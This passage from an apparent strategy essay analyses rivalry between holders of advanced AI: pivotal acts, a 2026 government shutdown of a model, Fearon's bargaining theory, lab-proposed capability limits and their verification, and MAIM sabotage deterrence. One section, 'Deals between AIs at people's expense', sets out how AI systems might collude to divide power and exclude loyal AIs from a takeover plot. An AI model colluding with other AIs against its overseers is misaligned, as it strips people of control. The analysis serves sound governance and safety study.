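A pivotal act would prevent AI from ever spreading to millions of holders, so nobody would have to monitor them. Its appeal depends heavily on how far AI would otherwise spread. Suppose the act has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe but ends the danger for good if it works. If each holder has the same 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe as before, the total risk from doing nothing would reach 30 per cent after 71 years with five holders, but after about three and a half years with 100.

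The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects both to the reasoning behind such plans and to their effects. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out the argument as he had heard it from dozens of people:

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group with a safe system lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system in the end.
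3. The first group should therefore use its AI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two claims, except that he says the world, not one group, lets the other projects continue. He denies that the conclusion follows, because the developer does not have to do everything itself. Before it has an AI that can destroy all its rivals' hardware, it will probably have earlier AIs that can do other surprising things. It can demonstrate these abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology.

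Some readers thought this missed the real disagreement. One replied that supporters of pivotal acts are more pessimistic about persuading governments, rather than mistaken in their logic, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. This seems right about the logic. If regulation is very unlikely to work, the case for a pivotal act becomes much more plausible, though a risky attack on every rival could still be worse than doing nothing. Another reader described a trade-off between political skill and technical power, in which a group with less of one needs more of the other.

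Critch's argument about the effects of such plans does not depend on how likely regulation is. A company that intends to attack its rivals has to hire people who accept that aim, which will make outsiders reluctant to work with it. As it grows, its staff will come to distrust each other. Once it has a powerful system, it will be under pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves. Employees who leave will tell others about the plan, and rival companies will race harder and fear for their safety.

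The stag hunt supports Critch's point about fear. With only two holders, attacking becomes the better choice for one of them once it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to attack. A company known to be planning a pivotal act could easily raise its rival's estimate above one-third, which would give the rival a reason to strike first. Critch predicts these effects but gives no examples of organisations that experienced them.

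Critch thinks humanity should develop tools that disable hardware without hurting people, for use if an AI escapes or a country builds one recklessly, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to use them. Herd has a similar hope. He wants the first groups with advanced AI to declare a worldwide halt, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits so that other governments agree.

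### Whether governments would allow wide release

In 2026 the American government acted against a new model, Fable. In a footnote, Herd takes "the government shutdown of Fable" as a sign that wide access to truly frontier AI, able to make superhuman progress on weapons and on AI itself, is highly unlikely.

On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who worked for their developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The shutdown was short. Before the ban, researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and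 which other public models could also find.

ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was widely available again by the end of June. Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers for a time, at the government's request.

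Later developments partly support Herd. The administration set up a system for reviewing advanced models before release. The system is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it de facto licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a legal power to block releases. The episode also fits Critch's view, since a demonstration by outsiders led a government to act within days of a model's release.

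But these controls leave out the models that spread most easily. Three people familiar with the review system told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026) that it does not cover open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the system explicitly does not restrict such models after release, and that a system built on voluntary cooperation was never likely to bind Chinese developers. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it.

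Open models then caught up with Fable 5 in about five months. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public, the model already scored higher than Fable 5, by Raschka's figures. The lag is somewhat longer in computer security, the skill that worried the government.

The Fable case therefore shows that a government can quickly restrict a company under its control, but it doesn't show that the government can stop similar abilities from spreading a few months later. Governments might react much more strongly to a model that could design superweapons, which is the kind of model Herd's remark is about. They would have to act before anyone released the weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

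Not everyone who downloads an open-weight model can do what Herd fears. Self-improvement takes a great many chips, so perhaps only a few hundred organisations could attempt it, even if millions had copied the model. Inventing a weapon may take far less computing power. The July attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000 in computing, which a small company or a wealthy individual could afford.

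## Whether rivals could strike a bargain instead of fighting

War destroys things that both sides want. If A and B can both foresee roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree on a similar division in advance and avoid the damage. The race between A's attack and B's defence left out this possibility. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) wrote that the central puzzle about war is why rational leaders ever miss a settlement that both would prefer, given that fighting always does damage.

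### Why some deal beats fighting

Fearon imagines two sides dividing something worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer a deal if A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B

Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 1, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would do better with any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

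Saying that A attacked because it expected to gain, or because no world government could stop it, does not explain a war. Both can be true even when there is a deal that A and its rival would prefer to fighting.

The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Fearon thought this a safe assumption for most state leaders, who want to keep what they have, with Hitler as a possible exception, but it is less safe for an AI with unusual aims. Suppose A values a share by its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. A would need a share of at least 0.71 to give up a war worth 0.5, but B will concede no more than 0.7, so no deal exists even though both sides are honest and would keep their word.

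Fearon found three reasons why rivals that don't like to gamble may fail to reach a deal: they may hide what they know, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement, or the prize may be impossible to divide. He found the third reason much less convincing than the other two.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Suppose A doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 0.1 or 0.3. A can safely demand 0.7, which B accepts in either case. It can also demand 0.9, which B accepts only if its losses would be 0.3. If A thinks the higher losses are 60 per cent likely and expects 0.5 from war, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. That is more than 0.7, so A makes the larger demand and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

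If B tells A that it would lose little by fighting, A learns nothing, because B would say so whether or not it was true. In July 1914, Germany's leaders dismissed Russian warnings about Serbia as bluster. A convincing signal has to be one that a bluffer would hesitate to send, such as mobilising an army, but such signals can themselves make war more likely.

Rivals may also disagree about who would win. With costs of 0.1 each, no deal is acceptable to both if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Those estimates add up to nearly 1.5. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about its own forces, and Japan could not explain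 its plan of attack without spoiling it.

Holders of superintelligence would face a worse form of this difficulty. A's best weapon might be a flaw in B's software that only A has found. Showing B the flaw would prove A's strength, but B would repair it. Rivals who judge each other by released products can also be badly wrong. In December 2026 Anthropic published capability figures that included three internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, notes that the company had released none of them and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model.

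### Promises that neither side can enforce

Even if rivals shared every secret, a deal could still fail because each side might be tempted to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can prove that he won't shoot.

Rivals are most tempted to break a deal when striking first improves their odds of winning. Each side will keep a deal only if its share is worth more than what it could expect to gain from a surprise attack. If each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, the range of deals that both would keep shrinks quickly as the advantage of striking first grows.

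| A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Shares for A that both sides would respect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 at most, with no margin |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | None |

Fearon doubted that states often face the situation in the last row. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought first-strike advantages mostly made other problems worse by narrowing the range of possible bargains. A long peace would be less reassuring between superintelligent rivals, because their weapons might be only months old. A surprise attack on a rival with no finished defence might also succeed almost every time, a much larger first-strike advantage than the last row assumes.

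He thought preventive war, in which one side attacks because it is getting weaker, was more common. In an example with ten periods, each worth 1 in total, the winner of a war keeps everything from then on. B's chance of winning is 0.4 now but only 0.1 from the next period, and a war reduces B's total by 0.1 once.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9.
- If B waits, A can give it at most the whole of the first period, worth 1. After that, A only has to match what B could get by fighting with its reduced chance, 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8.

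B attacks even though both sides would do better with a deal. If A would also lose 0.1 by fighting, both would gain from any division that gave B between 3.9 and 4.1 over the ten periods, such as 0.4 in each. A would willingly promise that today, but B knows that from the second period A could cut B's share to about 0.1 without provoking a war.

As Fearon points out, B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. B also doesn't need to think A is especially greedy or dishonest, since A's growing strength creates the incentive to break the promise.

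A smaller fall in B's chances would also lead to war. With these numbers, any drop from 0.4 to below one-third is enough to make B attack. In the earlier variant where A alone doubles its capability every four months, the ratio formula with m at 1 gives B a 0.41 chance in month 0 and 0.26 a year later. If each period lasts a year, B attacks in this case too. If both sides keep doubling at the same pace, B's chance stays the same every year, so B has no reason to hurry. The danger of preventive war therefore depends heavily on whether the leader is growing faster than its rival.

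Fearon identified one solution, in which the rising side hands over some of the sources of its new strength. A could give B the weights of each new model as soon as it is ready. A could not take the copies back, so this would be more convincing than a promise. A would also have to give B enough chips to run the model, and B would have to check that A had not kept anything better for itself.

### Prizes that cannot be split

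Rivals might be able to bargain even over supreme power, which two holders seemingly can't share. Fearon argued that almost any dispute allows side payments, turn-taking or a lottery. Mafia families, for example, have drawn lots for construction contracts.

Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes should count as a commitment problem, not a separate cause of war. In the running example, suppose A and B hold a lottery that gives A everything with a 0.6 chance and B everything otherwise. On average A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, which is better for both than war. But if A wins the draw, B has nothing, while fighting would still be worth 0.3 to it, so B fights unless something holds it to the result.

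Fearon's theory is better at explaining how war becomes possible than at predicting it. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. For superintelligent rivals, the theory can at most support a forecast that secrecy and weak promises raise the odds of war. It also treats each side as a single rational decision-maker. That may fit an AI better than a government, but a company with a divided board could fight for reasons the theory leaves out.

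### Whether AI systems could bind themselves better than states

An imperfect promise can still avert the preventive war. Suppose A promises B 0.4 in every period, and B thinks there is a chance q that A will cut its share from the second period. The deal is worth 4.0 to B if A keeps it and 1.2 if A breaks it. B accepts if 4.0 − 2.8q is more than the 3.9 it expects from war, so q has to be below about 3.6 per cent. If B stood to lose 1 by fighting instead of 0.1, it would accept a risk of up to 28 per cent. The less B would lose in a war, the more reliable A's promise has to be. Bargains would therefore be harder to strike if superintelligence reduced the losses from fighting, as a purely digital attack might.

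States have rarely been able to offer each other that much certainty, but AI systems might, because they are software. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both players submit the same program, with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise attack". Both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else, because any change would bring an attack. The rule is fragile, since a difference of one character between the programs is enough to end cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that instead search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, which allows two quite different programs to cooperate.

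Real AI systems are much harder to inspect. A language model consists of billions of numbers that no person can read as a list of rules, and current methods are nowhere near able to prove how it will behave. B would also have to know that the code it inspects is the code A actually runs, and that A has no second system hidden elsewhere. Inspection is also dangerous for A, because B could copy what it sees or look for weaknesses. It might be more practical to prove things only about a small program around the AI, such as one that automatically sends B its share, though A would still control the building where that program runs.

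The rivals could also build an enforcer together. In *AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin replied to, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new AI to enforce a treaty between their countries. Both sides then gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only the treaty AI, so they give up power at the same pace and neither can easily back out. This addresses Fearon's commitment problem, because the promise no longer depends on what A will want later.

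The difficulty then moves to designing the enforcer. If A is better than B at writing and checking software, A could hide a flaw in the enforcer that B would never find. B might insist on a simple design that it can fully check, but a simple enforcer may not be able to restrain two superintelligences. And an enforcer strong enough to overrule both sides would end the division of power that the bargain was meant to protect.

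In the most complete kind of deal, the AIs merge, replacing themselves with one system that pursues a weighted sum of their aims, such as 0.6 times A's aims plus 0.4 times B's. Afterwards nobody is left who would gain by breaking the agreement. But before the merger, each side has a reason to misdescribe its aims or exaggerate its strength to get a better weight. Merging also works only for AIs that act for themselves. If the AIs instead obey two rival governments, both governments still exist after the merger, and either may try to take over the new system.

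### Credible threats and clashing ideas of fairness

Credible commitments can stabilise agreements between AI systems, but they can also make threats more effective, as Anni Leskelä notes in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020). The paper surveys the ways AI systems might bind themselves and the practical problems with them. Credibility is also a central topic of Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

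Both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. If A can bind itself before the talks begin, it might commit to fighting unless it gets 0.65, and B might do the same for 0.4. Either demand alone leaves the other side better off than war. Together they add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole, so the two sides fight, and A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3. The faster each side can commit, the less time it has to find out what the other has done. States seldom face this problem in such a pure form, because leaders can usually find an excuse to back down.

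Two sides can also fail to agree when both want a fair deal. One idea of fairness is to share the gains from avoiding war equally, which gives A 0.6. Another is to divide the prize as equally as possible, which gives A only slightly more than 0.5. If A insists on the first and B on the second, their demands add up to nearly 1.1 times the prize.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Riché and colleagues, including Clifton, trained AI agents in simple games that had several cooperative outcomes, with players preferring different ones. Methods that usually produce cooperation broke down when the agents had learned different norms. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated much more often, but some failures remained, because an agent flexible enough to accept the other side's norm is also easier to exploit. If it always accepts what the other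 side calls fair, the other side can choose a norm that favours itself.

These were small agents in toy games, and there are reasons to expect more capable systems to do better. They could notice the clash and propose a compromise between the norms, or toss a coin. Models trained on similar human writing might also share ideas about fairness. But greater intelligence wouldn't settle which fair division is right or give A a reason to yield first. Developers could help by agreeing on a bargaining norm before their systems meet. That would be easiest while nobody knows who will be ahead, because each developer would have less reason to hold out for a norm that favours the leader.

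### Deals between AIs at people's expense

Peace between superintelligent systems could still be bad for people. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, raises the possibility that the systems would bargain with each other and leave people out. If AIs can inspect each other's code and people can't, two AIs may trust each other more than either trusts its human holder. They could then divide the world between themselves without fighting.

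*AI 2027* contains such a deal. In the ending where nearly everyone dies, the treaty is a sham. The two AIs do not intend to fight each other. Fear of war persuades people to hand power to the jointly designed enforcer, which serves a compromise between the two AIs' aims rather than either country's interests.

The argument's most important assumption is that the systems have aims of their own that conflict with people's. Two fully obedient AIs would bargain hard on behalf of their holders but have no reason to conspire against them. The argument also assumes that the systems can communicate without anyone noticing, that they no longer need people to run power stations and chip factories, and that they expect more from a takeover than people could credibly offer them for staying loyal.

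Suppose two AIs each get 20 per cent of everything under the present arrangement and people keep 60 per cent. A takeover would give each AI half if it worked and nothing if it failed, so joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If ten AIs now get 4 per cent each and would get 10 per cent each after a takeover, the threshold is still 40 per cent, but the plot is harder to keep secret. If each AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of being loyal and reporting the plot, two AIs avoid exposure 81 per cent of the time and ten only 35 per cent of the time. Ten plotters would therefore fall short of the threshold even if nothing else could go wrong.

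A large and varied population of AIs thus offers people some protection. That protection weakens if all the systems come from similar training, because they are then probably all loyal or all disloyal. It weakens further if the plotters can read other systems' code well enough to identify the loyal ones and exclude them. The tools that would make promises between AIs credible therefore help people only if the AIs obey people. If they don't, a deal could pass the first two tests of stability but fail the third.

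### The capability limits proposed in late 2026

The leading American companies have started to discuss a bargain of their own. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress be measured by a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

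Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared, or cautious companies will fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

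A common limit could remove B's reason for a preventive attack, which A's bare promise could not. If A stops at the limit, B catches up three months later and C nine months later, so B's chances no longer fall. A would give up its lead. The top American companies' released models were roughly level in late 2026, so the leader among them might have little to lose by signing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and a limit that lets others catch up would serve that aim.

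Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores in return. Both companies gave rivals information they normally guard, and Pachocki acknowledged that publication would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. By Fearon's reasoning, this disadvantage makes the disclosures somewhat better evidence of good faith than a statement would be, although neither company gave up any ability to race.

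*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out Kaplan's three objections to basing a limit on perplexity, with figures.

- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic's index of overall capability puts them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 and was less capable, at 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3.
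- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change its training so that the score looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- **It could make AI less safe.** Companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks of this kind contributed to some of its recent incidents.

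Kaplan suggested also tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Even honest scores are hard to compare. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company measures on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. One reason, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. If one divides the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.67. A limit that barred errors below 0.7 per token would stop the second model and allow the first. OpenAI staff replied that they had made no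 specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard. That seems right, but the adjustment would give rivals one more thing to argue about, and each company would know which method favoured it.

### What it would take to verify a limit

A workable limit would have to cover finished but unreleased models, because rivals have most reason to fear those. Outsiders therefore need to work inside AI companies. In September 2026 leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such evaluators check how much AI research is done by AI, how well people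 oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

Secrecy remains a serious obstacle. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. An evaluator trusted by both sides could in principle see everything and report only whether a company was within the limit. But the rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without being able to check it, and in METR's case even the researchers who saw the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

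Inspectors could look at chips instead of models. A cap on the size of a single training run would miss a lot, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to an Anthropic co-founder cited by 机器之心. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 per cent to 20. They think basic logs would be too easy to falsify, but that further audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, a company allowed 20 per cent could secretly use 26, nearly a third over its limit.

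Someone also has to decide what counts as improving capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and serving customers. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

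Checks have to be fast as well as accurate. Suppose A and B have both stopped at the limit and B secretly starts again. If capability doubles every month and inspectors arrive three months later, B will already be eight times as capable as A, and the discovery may come too late to matter. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, added that a limit on models alone lets companies keep improving their methods. They could then jump well past the limit as soon as it ended, and a thief who stole the methods could jump past it too. Every month of such a pause would increase the reward for breaking it, so Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power.

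Within one country, a government can enforce a bargain between rival developers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American law require outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to trust each other's promises, but it would not bind developers in China. Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. To enforce a limit on a major power, that body would need the authority to inspect the country's data centres and penalise it for cheating, which no state has yet offered. Until one does, a state that catches a rival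 breaking a limit can only respond with its own measures, from trade restrictions to sabotage.

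## Whether threats and alliances could keep the balance

The best-known plan for keeping a balance without a world authority relies on sabotage. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang published it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under this plan, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

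Suppose A and B are two rivals. If A builds a superintelligence and controls it, A can dominate B. If A loses control, the system may destroy both. B's survival is in danger either way, so B has good reason to stop the project, and if A knows this, A has less reason to begin.

### What would trigger sabotage

The main trigger, according to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, is recursive self-improvement without human researchers, which they call an "intelligence recursion". The original plan also lists skill at sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. Once a rival crosses the line, the response escalates in steps:

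1. Secret sabotage, such as quietly spoiling training runs.
2. Open cyberattacks on the project.
3. Physical attacks on data centres.
4. Wider hostilities that also hit targets unrelated to AI.

Each step gives A a chance to back down and lets B find out whether a milder measure is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because AI projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres cost billions and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

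The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a project succeeds |
| What a state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | A way to reach the rival's AI project |
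| Must it know who attacked? | Yes | No |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | "Some years", until something more stable replaces it |

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks the difference is a serious flaw. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that peace held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their argument never depended on the nuclear comparison, and that a closer parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

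### Hidden progress and unclear red lines

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested the plan against seven conditions for one party, B, to deter another, A. A must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a line that B can both monitor and describe clearly. B's ability and will to act must be believable. The penalty must outweigh what A hopes to gain, and A must base its decisions on what it stands to gain and lose. Abecassis thinks the line is the plan's greatest weakness.

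In late 2026, people still direct AI research, but they do a little less of the work with each new model. A rival that waited for fully autonomous research before acting might never be able to identify the day it began.

Watching from abroad makes this harder. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a finished model with tools and further training. A foreign intelligence service has to judge this from stolen documents, intercepted messages and satellite pictures. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's authors acknowledge.

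Even a fairly good intelligence service could raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that A has crossed the line, and that B's analysts detect 80 per cent of real crossings but also report a crossing in 10 per cent of cases where there was none. If they report a crossing, the chance that they are right is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47 per cent.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis points out that this is circular. B needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it gets them only if the threat already works. B could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until A let inspectors in, which would be ordinary blackmail between nuclear powers.

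Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but no one has taken down the power grid. States could also clarify their limits through talks or, if talks failed, through the first mild acts of sabotage. Abecassis worried that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections have it taking months or years.

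The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. A national blackout is a single event that everybody would notice, but a state could approach autonomous research gradually, through many ordinary product releases. Vague limits may discourage a sudden push, but they do much less to deter this kind of slow progress.

### What sabotage could achieve

Sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and AI chips are spread over many sites with different owners. Missiles would also have difficulty hitting enough targets. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

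How reliable sabotage has to be depends on what a failed bid would cost A. Take the earlier values of 100 for victory and 70 for peace, and let a bid that rivals stop be worth F. If sabotage works with probability s, A holds back when

100(1 − s) + Fs < 70

| Value to A of a bid that rivals stop | How often sabotage must work |
|---|---|
| 20 | More than 37.5% of the time |
| 60 | More than 75% of the time |
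| 70 (no worse than holding back) | No chance is high enough |

The last row is close to an objection that Mazarr and two RAND colleagues raised. A loses its project whether it gives it up voluntarily or carries on until B wrecks it, so it might as well try. The threat deters A only if it includes some further punishment, and Abecassis fears that adding such a punishment would push states towards the most dangerous step, attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

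Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but they think the threat would still be useful. The racer would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. If it ignored every warning, the others would at least know its intentions.

Having several rivals also makes the threat stronger, because only one of them has to succeed. If each rival has an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 per cent with two rivals and 49 per cent with three. The figure for two is just short of the 37.5 per cent in the table's first row. But any rival could also attack by mistake. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of attacking on a false alarm, the chance that at least one of three rivals would do so in a given year would be 14 per cent.

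In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Mutual sabotage could still help the leader. Suppose A is three months ahead of B, and sabotage makes a project lose one month's progress in every three. If only A is sabotaged, B catches up in nine months. If both are sabotaged, B needs 4.5 months instead of three to reach the point where A is now. With that longer lag, A's chance of disabling B before B can defend itself rises from 0.62 to 0.89, provided that the sabotage slows the research but not the attack or the defence.

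### The pressure to strike early

B's threat is useful only while B can still carry it out. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the strike. This gives B a reason to act early and A a reason to hurry. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

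Escalation in steps also depends on leaders having time to pause between them. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a possible "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can understand what is happening. A secret attack on a training run might set off an automatic counter-attack, and the two sides could reach the third or fourth step before either government had contacted the other.

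Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics' objections apply to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, and that agreed steps, talks and inspections should make the temptation less dangerous. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. In the running example, C could therefore be a greater danger to A than B is, even though C is further behind.

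They are probably right that the danger comes from the race, but this doesn't prove that threatening sabotage reduces it. Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also collect better intelligence, keep up in AI, and hide, disperse and protect its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry harder to damage.

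The two plans conflict on whether to protect data centres. MAIM depends on them staying vulnerable, and its supporters would treat heavy protection as a sign of bad intentions. Mazarr wants them protected so that nobody gains by striking first. His advice suits the world he expects, in which superintelligence emerges gradually and arrives in some fields years before others. If A and B keep doubling at the same pace, protection removes the temptation to strike first and does B little harm. But if A alone doubles every four months, protecting A's data centres takes away B's last means of stopping A.

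### A lasting balance or a delay

MAIM's supporters present it as a temporary measure. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off a destabilising project for some years while states set up the inspections that a firmer agreement would need. Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can observe these activities. This would delay some of AI's benefits.

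A delay could still have a lasting effect if it changed who arrived first. Suppose sabotage erases A's three-month lead, so that A and B reach superintelligence at about the same time. On the earlier assumptions, A's chance of disabling B before B can defend itself falls from 0.62 to about 0.06.

The threat looks much harder to maintain after that, because better methods reduce the number of chips a project needs. If a project needs a million chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, it will need about 4,000 in five years and 17 in ten. A data centre with a million chips is easy to find and hit, but 17 chips would be much harder to find because they fit in a cupboard.

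Superintelligent defenders might also make their systems too secure to sabotage. If attackers kept the advantage instead, the threat of sabotage would remain believable, but so would the threat of any other surprise attack, including one meant to disarm a rival completely.

### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent

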